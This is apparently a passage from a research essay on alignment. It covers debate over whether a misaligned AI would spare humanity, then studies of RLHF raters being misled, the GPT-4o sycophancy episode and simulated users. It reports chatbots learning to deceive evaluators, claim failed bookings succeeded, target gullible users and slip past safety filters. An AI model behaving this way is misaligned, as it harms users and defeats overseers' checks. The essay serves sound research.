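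An AI could also start with the people who already exist. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one with a drive a little like curiosity and another a little like conservationism. It might preserve a humanity that it has "edited to be more palatable to it", much as human conservationists might edit mosquitoes that kill children. (Whether an edited or newly made person's contentment is worth anything in itself is a separate question.)

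They also distinguish having some human values from having all of them at a low weight. An AI that had every human value at a weight of one millionth might eventually give people a millionth of the universe and let them live well there, but an AI that had most human values at full weight might not. Their example is an AI that lacks only the preference for novelty, and so repeats the same best day forever. They don't expect that outcome, since anyone able to instil all the other values could probably stop the AI in time. But the example undermines the idea that an AI that is 95 per cent nice will leave people with 95 per cent of a good future, or even a small share of one.

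### Christiano's argument from the human example

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks Soares is far too confident that an AI with strange goals would care so little about people that it would use them for raw material. Christiano is not an optimist, though. In their exchanges in 2023, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

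He starts by estimating, in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Most of that gain comes from speed, because the fastest possible industrial growth would ruin the climate, and keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI by about a month. Humanity's yearly income is roughly $100 trillion, so a trillionth of it is $100. People would spend far more than that on treating fictional characters well, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. When an AI has so little to gain, even a very slight preference for or against people decides whether it spares them.

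Another reason Soares expected the AI to kill people is that they might build a rival superintelligence. One participant replied that giving each human several superintelligent guards would take few resources compared with feeding that human.

Christiano then argues that slight care for the weak may be fairly common among minds. Humans care a little about even powerless creatures, including whether actual cows get what the cows want. If people only liked the look of cows, he says, "cow-shaped objects" could satisfy them better than cows do. He thinks humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources to the preferences of whatever weak agents exist, with cows getting a small part of that. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as about 90 per cent sure that an AI would give less than a trillionth. Such an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only intelligent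 species anyone has observed.

A mind with many unrelated preferences is also more likely to have a kind one. Suppose it has 1,000 independent preferences, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If instead either all the preferences are kind or none are, the chance stays at 0.1 per cent.

One species is a small sample, and humans may be flattering themselves by assuming that other minds share their quirks. Christiano replies that this would be a good objection to predicting that AIs will like art, since people only ask about art because they like it. But any species, kind or not, that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will spare it.

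Yudkowsky has listed about ten accidents of human history that may have made people kind, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of using empathy to predict others. Unlike Yudkowsky, Christiano concludes from the list that if many separate causes each add a little kindness, other minds will probably have some causes of their own. For example, developers reward chatbots for appearing kind, and chatbots learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind. Christiano accepts, though, that evolution shaped human motives before people were very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If they trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a real handicap, the kindness would disappear.

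Competition between AIs might remove it too, as others in the discussion pointed out, because an AI that devotes no resources to humans can grow slightly faster. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that an AI with long-term plans could compete as hard as any other and be kind later. He thought this might fail in an all-out race, where protecting people from boiling oceans would take a lot of resources.

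### Many ways to satisfy weak agents

Soares accepts that a trillionth of an AI's resources could give people an enjoyable future if the AI spent it in exactly the right way. But he thinks this is unlikely, because "satisfying the preferences of weak agents" could mean too many things. An AI might grant people's wishes, and only those who wished most carefully would survive. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up.

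The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives other readings of "free people getting what they want". An AI could fulfil people's wishes for revenge as well as for love. It could hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let people change but push the changes in a direction it prefers.

Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could instead satisfy them in a way that led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. An AI with a slight preference does not set aside resources for that preference alone. If one outcome satisfies it and also serves a stronger preference, the AI will choose that outcome. Suppose Mink slightly wants weak agents to be content and strongly wants its partners to express delight. Artificial partners that are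 weak, content and constantly delighted would satisfy both preferences, so Mink would not want to use any resources on people.

Christiano thinks this makes kindness look much harder than it is. Someone who tries to help another creature and sees that it hates the help will usually try something else. Ordinary respect for people's autonomy would be enough to spare them, without a correct theory of what they would want after ideal reflection. Soares replied that he was less worried about help that people hate than about a series of changes that people accept one by one, ending somewhere they would never have chosen. He compared this to giving teenagers the power to commit permanently to their current philosophy.

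Christiano's argument depends heavily on the number of bad readings. In the example with 1,000 preferences, suppose that only one kind preference in a hundred would leave existing people alive and unaltered. Each preference then has a 0.001 per cent chance of being kind in that way, and the chance that at least one is falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. Neither Christiano nor Soares has a way to measure that fraction. During the exchange, Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them, and he was willing to give preferences about existing agents a chance of at least one in a thousand.

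### Particular people or a kind of thing

Who is right depends on what the AI would care about. If it cares about contented weak agents in general, it will compare humans with everything else it could make from the same matter, and it will probably prefer something else. This holds whether the AI devotes a millionth of its resources to such agents or half. If it cares about the particular beings that exist, a facsimile won't satisfy it, because the facsimile isn't one of them. Christiano's point about how few resources humans would need applies only in this second case, where a trillionth of the AI's resources may be enough.

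Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks an AI that was considerate towards something human-like would care about a kind of thing, and would prefer its own ideal of that kind to current humans. For a language model, he speculates, the ideal might be a mind much better suited to producing internet text. He also suspects that after enough reflection he himself would give no special weight to beings alive in 2022. Christiano answered that treating existing and possible creatures impartially is typical of utilitarians and very rare among other people. Greenblatt thought that most humans, on reflection, would want to preserve existing beings who did not want to die.

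The way people treat dogs gives some support to both sides. Breeders have reshaped dogs to suit human taste, often harming the dogs' health, but few owners would swap their own dog for a better one. That loyalty seems to come from living with a particular animal. Mink's training is faintly similar, since it rewards Mink for keeping the same customers. But a partner that couldn't leave would do even better by that measure.

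Even if the AI cared about particular people, it could still alter them. It would avoid this only if it also cared about what each person wants now, including whether they want to change.

These distinctions affect what people mean when they estimate the chance of survival. Greenblatt first estimated a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people if it took over. He later lowered this to perhaps 20 per cent, with a 40 per cent chance that more than half of humanity would die. He does not count people as killed if the AI preserves their brains and revives them later. Soares says that most people he meets would call it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and later ran a copy of their brains.

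Soares does not think an AI has to share all human tastes for things to go well. In an earlier post, *niceness is unnatural*, he argues that people who really care about others do well partly because humans can detect those who only pretend to. He thinks it is hard to make an AI care, but writes that if a similar kind of caring turned out to be fairly easy to instil, the AI could cooperate with people and leave them a large share of the stars, even if its tastes in art and humour were alien.

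### Replies to the book, and evidence from chatbots

Critics of the book have mostly questioned whether training would produce such strange wants. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that evolution had no engineer who could stop it, look at the results, devise clever tests and make changes. Mink's makers could do all of these things. For example, they could let it choose between a grumpy customer and a program that praises everything it says.

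Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their online material that an AI weak enough to test safely is in a different situation from one that could kill everyone. Kraus says they don't make clear why there should be such a clean break between the two. In Mink's case there may not be one. The ability to make partners more satisfying than people could develop gradually, and a preference for them might show up while the partners were still crude and the AI was easy to retrain. Testing for that preference would become less informative once Mink understood what its makers hoped to see.

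Carlsmith takes the worry about alien drives seriously but finds it less troubling for AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help with safety research. Such an AI might prefer artificial partners to people but have no means of replacing anyone.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, take the behaviour of current models as evidence against the book's account of alien drives. They are not neutral, because they published the essay on the website of Mechanize, whose critics, they write, say its work will destroy the world. Their complaint is partly fair. A chatbot that cared about its users would be helpful today, but so would one like Mink that could not yet make its own partners. Friendly chatbots therefore don't support the book's account, though they are also only weak evidence against it.

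A reader commenting on Transformer, a publication about AI, responds to the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares have no compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around. The reader thinks it is obvious that people would not want to be the monkeys. That is a good reason to fear such a future, but it leaves open whether an AI would keep humans or replace them with something it liked better.

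Yudkowsky and Soares see an early form of Mink's preference in current chatbots. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training has given these models something like a basic urge to flatter, which goes badly wrong with users at risk of psychosis. Figures from Anthropic that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in 2026 are more mixed. A classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. An AI that wanted only approval would probably flatter people more often than that, unless it had learned that too much flattery puts them off. A chatbot can't choose its users, so its conversations don't show whether it would replace those users with others who were easier to delight.

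## Raters persuaded to approve

A chatbot in use today can't create its own users, so its approval has to come from real people, but their ratings can still fail to reflect what is good for them. A user might click thumbs-up because an answer is right, or because it is wrong in a way they can't spot, and a training process that counts clicks treats both the same.

### How a rating becomes a reward

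A *rater* is a person, or a model standing in for one, whose judgement serves as a training signal. To fit a reward model, developers usually pay annotators to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)). A one-point lead gives a chance of about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead about 88 per cent. Fitting adjusts the scores until these percentages match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. Training then makes the AI more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. Developers can use users' reactions in much the same way, except that the fitted model predicts a single click instead of a choice between two answers.

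This calculation uses only the raters' choices. If they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one often enough, the wrong answer gets the higher score, even though the fitting has worked correctly.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things that are easy to confuse: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what automatic score it receives. Developers can usually tell when the automatic score differs from people's judgement by reading some of the answers, but this helps much less when people's judgement is wrong, because the reader is the one who is mistaken.

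*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue on an online forum, describes how training could widen this second gap. Suppose a model's answers contain a few accidental misrepresentations. Raters mark down the ones they catch and reward the ones they miss, so after many rounds the ones that remain are hard to catch. One participant objects that most good ratings go to answers that really are good, so training should also instil some of what people want. That seems right, but how much it helps depends on how often raters err and whether the model can predict when they will.

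### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when the ratings come from users. They simulated the users with a language model, which read each conversation from the user's point of view and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. How faithfully such a *user simulator* represents a person is a separate question. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most cases.

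Williams and colleagues built four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a better rating than a good one.

| Setting | What raised the rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a wish to drink, gamble, steal and so on | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Help with bookings | No mention that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
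| Advice on a risky action | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the chatbot held many conversations, with only one or two replies in each. Williams and colleagues took the best-rated sixteenth as examples to imitate and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid. They then updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. The method has no special means of seeking out new strategies, so the chatbot could find harmful replies only by chance, but it did so within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model, also learned to give harmful replies.

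At first, every simulated user could be swayed. That is implausible for the therapy setting, since plenty of people would rate a hard truth above encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore split the simulated therapy users into two groups. Background notes described users in one group as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and users in the other as making their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users belonged to the first group, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving nearly everyone else sound advice. It could do this without the word "gullible" in the notes, by using other cues.

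The ratings of 98 per cent of users can't stop a model from learning to give harmful replies to the other 2 per cent, because the two groups rate different replies. Suppose ordinary users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 2, while easily swayed users rate sound advice 4 and encouragement 9. Giving everyone sound advice gets an average rating of 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92, and giving everyone encouragement gets 2.14. Giving encouragement only to the easily swayed users, and sound advice to the rest, gets 8.02. The gain over sound advice for everyone is only 0.1, but the majority never see the harmful replies, so their ratings don't reduce it. A smaller minority would make the gain smaller but not negative. Noise in real ratings might hide a small enough gain, though Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect fading as the share of easily swayed users shrank.

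The remedies they tried were disappointing. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, but the chatbot still encouraged harmful habits in the therapy setting. Its scores on publicly available safety tests improved, which could easily reassure a developer who relied on them. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations with harmful replies before training. This worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead nudged users away from booking at all, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often missed this. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot learned to misbehave from the borderline ones that were left.

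Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected these changes, and they detected none in the chatbot trained with a user group in which 2 per cent were swayable. Someone testing that chatbot as an average user would have seen it behave well.

The experiment's obvious weakness is that its designers made up the users. They made the booking tool always fail and risky actions turn out pleasantly. Williams and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether such behaviour can emerge, not how common it would be. The result is convincing on that narrower question. If some raters reward harm and the model can recognize them, ordinary training can teach it to target them. Finding out whether real people can be misled into approving would require testing real people.

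### Real evaluators, wrong answers

Wen and colleagues recruited two groups of raters. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgements. Each rater saw answers from models before and after training on human feedback, without knowing which was which, and never saw the same question twice.

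For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model on two rewards. They fitted one to people's judgements of arguments on this task and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
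| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at either task, but evaluators' approval rate for their work rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Evaluators judging the first of these models were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance when there are two answers to choose from.

The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they weren't slacking. But that model had become good at passing the few simple tests people tend to write, and its code was more tangled and harder to check by reading. On the reading questions, the trained models invented more relevant-looking evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently, while untrained models sometimes set out to defend one answer and ended up defending the other.

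Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness, instead of a stand-in for human judgement, to check whether any training that makes a model more fluent also makes its mistakes more persuasive. Those models got more answers right and, when wrong, misled people far less. This is the most useful result in the paper because it shows that the problem came from what the reward measured.

The finding has limits. The models were small even by the standards of 2024, and people with more time or better tools would presumably catch more errors. The programming reward was also rather crude, so it is not very surprising that the model learned to satisfy evaluators who did little checking. Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that evaluators checked little more than that.

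Paid evaluators are harder to game than users in one respect. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. A user's conversation, and perhaps a stored memory of earlier ones, gives the model clues about that person, and Williams and colleagues argue that the model can use them to tailor its tricks.

### Hearts, thumbs and the GPT-4o update

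Companies have trained chatbots on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict when a user would give a chatbot's message a heart. They combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. With the heaviest weight on hearts, the chatbot received 28 per cent more of them in a live test, while its average helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the gain was about 28 extra hearts for every 100,000 messages.

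The chatbot got hearts partly by being more cheerful and partly by saying goodbye. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. In a few conversations, the chatbot kept saying goodbye to someone who had shown no wish to leave. The example is harmless, even funny, and the hearts came from real people, but Han and colleagues weren't trying to earn hearts for farewells. Giving hearts less weight avoided the repeated goodbyes but also gave up about two thirds of the gain.

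A more serious episode began on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and other features. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored its use for two days, changed its standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day.

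In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because the company changed several things at once, nobody can say how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

Before the release, some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. It had used users' approval both as part of the reward and as a check on the result, and a check like that can't catch a model that has become too good at winning approval.

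### How people rate conversations that weaken their judgement

Neither episode shows what happens to the users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They count a conversation as *disempowering* if it leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. A transcript seldom shows whether that happened, so they mostly had a model rate the potential for it.

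Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might badly distort someone's beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations. In some of these, Claude agreed with people that they were under surveillance or that they were prophets. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, values or actions. The share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and regretting it, but it was still above average when they seemed to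 have adopted false beliefs.

The drop in ratings after regretted actions is less informative than it seems, because the classifier identified those cases partly by users' expressions of regret. People who rate conversations may also be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. The result for false beliefs is harder to dismiss. It is what we would expect if people didn't know that a conversation had misled them and so had no reason to rate it lower.

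A reward model need not reproduce users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, sampled 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches. If the reward model favoured disempowering replies, their share should have risen with batch size, but it stayed roughly level. So this reward model didn't favour disempowering replies as the raw ratings did, but it also didn't reduce the chatbot's existing tendency to produce them. The model used to identify disempowering replies was noisy, which could have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

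### What companies do with ratings now

OpenAI said in its first statement after the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A few days later it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when trials with users looked good. The later promise is more valuable because it allows other evidence to override users' approval.

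Weighting long-term satisfaction helps when people eventually find out they were wrong to approve, as a traveller with no booking will at the airport. It doesn't help when they never find out. Later ratings also depend on memory, which can misrepresent the experience. The forum dialogue on human ratings gives the example of a day at a theme park in which queues take up 95 per cent of the time but perhaps 30 per cent of the memory. A park that optimised for visitors' recollections would have little reason to shorten the queues.

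*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators. The team found users' reactions too noisy to rely on, and eventually used predictions of two of them, a thumbs-up and a continued conversation, only to help select examples for the model to imitate. The reward model scored the twelfth version above the previous one in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on users' conversations. But on internal conversations that share had dropped to 43.7 per cent, and in a live test one of the two measures of engagement fell. The team now treats any share above 65 per cent as a warning. This is a practical version of the advice, from Marklund and colleagues' theorem, to optimize a poor proxy only weakly.

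All of this protects the measurement, but whether it protects the user is less clear. Meta wanted to raise engagement, and the best versions raised the amount of engagement per active user by up to 19.4 per cent. A chatbot could do that by being enjoyable to talk to or by being hard to stop using.

Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. It also says its safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time, so they can miss a pattern that builds up over weeks. It proposes studying users over longer periods.

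### A rater who is fooled and a rater who is changed

*Feedback gaming* means getting good ratings from users in ways that do not serve them. The AI exploits a flaw in how someone comes to approve but leaves the person much as they were. The user with the imaginary booking still wants a ticket and approves only because they think they have one, so they stop approving once they learn the truth. Williams and colleagues chose the term to distinguish this from "tampering", in which the AI changes the person in a lasting way, for instance by shifting what they value, so that they go on approving even when they know all the facts.

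Conversations of one or two replies could hardly have produced the second kind. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable for them to learn much.

A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the person would withdraw the rating after learning what the AI did and why it worked. The false beliefs in Anthropic's data fall somewhere in between. Someone could in principle correct them, but most of the people concerned kept believing them, and some had ended relationships because of them. The test also gives the wrong answer for people who have been thoroughly changed, since they would stand by the rating. Formal models of changing preferences are attempts to specify whose verdict should count in that case.

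### Flattery without a plan

A sceptic could reply that most of this is ordinary flattery and error. People flatter each other, and language models learned to write from people. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how much of models' sycophancy comes from training on feedback and how much from the text they first learned from. Anthropic stresses that the users in its study "are not being passively manipulated". They ask what to do, ask for the message to send, and accept what they get. The person giving the rating is the person the designers wanted the AI to satisfy, so it seems a stretch to say that anything has been substituted.

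The sceptic is probably right about intention. Williams and colleagues let one of their trained chatbots reason privately before replying. It sometimes wrote about manipulating or deceiving users, but it nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such written reasoning may not reflect what actually produces the reply, but it is poor evidence of a scheme to trade the user's welfare for a rating.

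But a substitute can satisfy the goal even if the model isn't scheming. The designers wanted the approval people give when a chatbot has served them well, but the reward counted approval of any kind. If training makes approval given for other reasons more common, then something other than good service is meeting the goal, whether or not the model intends it. The evidence that training has this effect is uneven. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training, with real evaluators and a control, and found the effect on two narrow tasks. Han and colleagues found it with real users and farewells. Anthropic's conversations can't settle the question because they include no comparison with a model trained differently, and disempowering conversations became more common during 2025 for reasons that Sharma and colleagues could not untangle.

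The sceptic's argument about scale is stronger. A flattered user is much better off than one whom an AI has replaced. Flattered users can check what a chatbot tells them against their jobs, friends and bank balances, and they can complain. The GPT-4o update lasted only days after its public release. A simulated user has nothing outside the conversation to check against, and will complain only if its training and instructions lead it to.

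## Language models used in place of human users

A chatbot may need many thousands of practice conversations before reinforcement learning improves it, and hiring a person for each one would be slow and expensive. Developers therefore often have one language model play the user while they train or test another. Simulated users also spare real ones from a half-trained model's mistakes and let developers repeat a test as often as they like. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the idea of simulating users to early research on dialogue systems.

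When a language model is used in place of human users, the designers supply the substitute for people, so the optimizer doesn't have to find one. The designers use the model's reactions as evidence of how people would react, knowing that it isn't a person and not caring whether it is happy. The model becomes a decoy if an assistant can do well with it in ways that would not work with people.

Critics make two complaints about simulators, and each needs its own evidence. One is that an assistant's score with a simulated user is a poor guide to how it will do with people. The other is that assistants trained on simulators learn to do well with them in ways that serve people less well. A simulator can give an assistant the wrong score without making it any worse, though it may also make the assistant worse if that score is used in training.

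### How the score depends on the simulator

In τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks, the simulator receives instructions for a task such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. It writes an opening message and answers the assistant's replies until it ends the conversation. A program then checks whether the company's database is in the right state. The assistant relies on the simulator for information, so a helpful simulator makes a high score easier to get, even though it doesn't do the scoring.

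Other developers have a third model read the conversation and grade the assistant. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) instead has the user simulator privately rate each reply from 1 to 5 before writing its next message, and uses the rating as the assistant's reward. This method trained assistants about as well as outside judges did, with less than half the computation.

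Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read real conversations with ChatGPT and guessed how satisfied each user had been, partly from what the user wrote next. In about 85 per cent of cases the user had neither criticized nor praised the reply, so Gemini had little evidence to use. The researchers then trained smaller models to play users and produce similar ratings. An assistant trained with these simulators therefore learns to satisfy a model that imitates Gemini's guesses about how people felt. The guesses still have some value, since the trained simulators' ratings agreed with human judgements better than those of ordinary models of the same size.

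Language models can replace people almost entirely in the process. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Simia in which one language model plays the user, the assistant and the assistant's surroundings. Simia produces more than 90,000 artificial training steps from a handful of example conversations.

### Customers who are too easy

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison of simulated users with real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in all 165 of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task. Afterwards, the participants answered a survey about whether the assistant had succeeded and what it was like to deal with. The researchers also had 31 simulators attempt the same tasks with the same assistant.

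The simulators differed from people in how they wrote, gave information, handled uncertainty and reacted when things went wrong. The table gives examples from GPT-4o and UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users.

| Kind of difference | Measure | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Short messages | 29.0% of turns | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Style | Polite wording | 15.3% of turns | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
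| Information | Identifiers, such as order numbers | 2.6 per turn | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% of turns | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Reaction | Changes of approach | 8.4% of turns | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

A person might start by asking for help with a return and giving only a first name, while a language model simulating a user would give a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. When the assistant made a mistake, people were more likely to complain that this was ridiculous, and simulators were more likely to politely suggest trying something else.

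Zhou and colleagues call the result an "easy mode". The assistant succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8 per cent of tasks.

Simulators also rated the assistant more generously than people did in the survey. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55 per cent of the scale for human-likeness and 18 per cent for overall quality, although it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an overall index of resemblance to people, which averages the behavioural measures with agreement on success rates and ratings. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

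The success rates call for some caution because τ-bench's automatic check is a poor guide to whether people think a conversation succeeded. People judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. The participants were also paid to play a role, and someone who had really lost money on a flight would probably be less patient, so the true gap may be wider. The behavioural measures rely on word counts, which are approximate and don't show that a particular complaint was a response to a particular mistake.

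Even so, the evidence for the first complaint is strong, at least for customer service in English. The same kinds of difference appeared in both domains and across a wide range of models, and telling a simulator to behave more like a person did not fix them. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on their findings, some of its behavior became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. That test covered only 50 tasks, and better instructions may exist.

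### Some people are harder to stand in for

A simulator can match people's average behaviour and still be wrong about many individuals. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to attempt 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. They chose the tasks by running each candidate five times with a simulated user and taking three for each number of successes from zero to five, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50 per cent by design.

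The assistant's success rate with white American participants who spoke Standard American English was 50.6 per cent, almost exactly the same as with the simulator. With black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English, it was 39.4 per cent. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent respectively, though the older African American Vernacular English group had only 22 people. A company that tested its assistant only on the simulator would have estimated the average success rate accurately for the first group of customers but overestimated it for the second.

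Simulated users succeeded too rarely on some tasks and too often on others, which the averages hide. Americans succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks that simulated users never completed, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks that simulated users completed three times out of five. Some of the first difference may be luck, since a task with a true success rate of 31 per cent would still fail five times in a row about one time in six. Luck of this kind is less likely to explain the second difference. Results also depended on which model played the user. Changing it from one version of Claude to another raised the same assistant's score on the full set of retail tasks from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent.

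Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the assistant alone for 48.9 per cent of the simulated failures but only 24.5 per cent of the human ones. In the human failures, the user had more often misunderstood or left something out. Developers who studied only the simulated failures might therefore focus on correcting the assistant's mistakes when real customers needed it to handle their own mistakes better.

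### Models trained to write like users

Most simulators are assistants told to act as users, which goes against their training. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could stay in the role. In one test, a simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, refrained from answering only 39 per cent of the time. It also almost never recognized when a conversation should end. More capable assistants were often worse at playing users.

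Naous and colleagues instead took a language model that had not been trained as an assistant and trained it on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. The resulting model, UserLM-8B, kept to its role 94 per cent of the time. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, scored UserLM-8B's messages as 80 per cent likely to be human-written on average, compared with 90 per cent for real users' messages and 3 per cent for GPT-4o's imitations.

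GPT-4o scored 74.6 per cent on a set of coding and mathematics problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4 per cent when the new simulator, UserLM-8B, did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as more realistic. They may be right, but they did not have people attempt the same problems. UserLM-8B also passed on less of the information needed to solve them, so GPT-4o may have scored lower because the simulator was incompetent rather than lifelike.

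Zhou and colleagues suspect that UserLM-8B is incompetent in their setting. It scored only 62.0 on their index, below most of the general-purpose models they list, and sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. It was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, where users seldom have to follow a page of instructions about a flight. So neither a lower score nor a high one is evidence of realism by itself.

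### What assistants learn from simulated users

An assistant could learn bad habits from a simulator without manipulating anyone. Suppose a clarifying question lowers its score by one point when the user has already provided all the relevant information, and raises it by two points when something is missing. If a simulator provides all the relevant information at the start of 80 per cent of conversations, asking changes the average score by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, so training discourages questions. If real users do so in only 40 per cent, asking them would raise the average score by 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.8.

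The numbers above are invented, but Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in behaviour in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. People's first messages contained, on average, 56 per cent of the details of what they wanted, while those of ordinary language models playing users contained 70 to 77 per cent.

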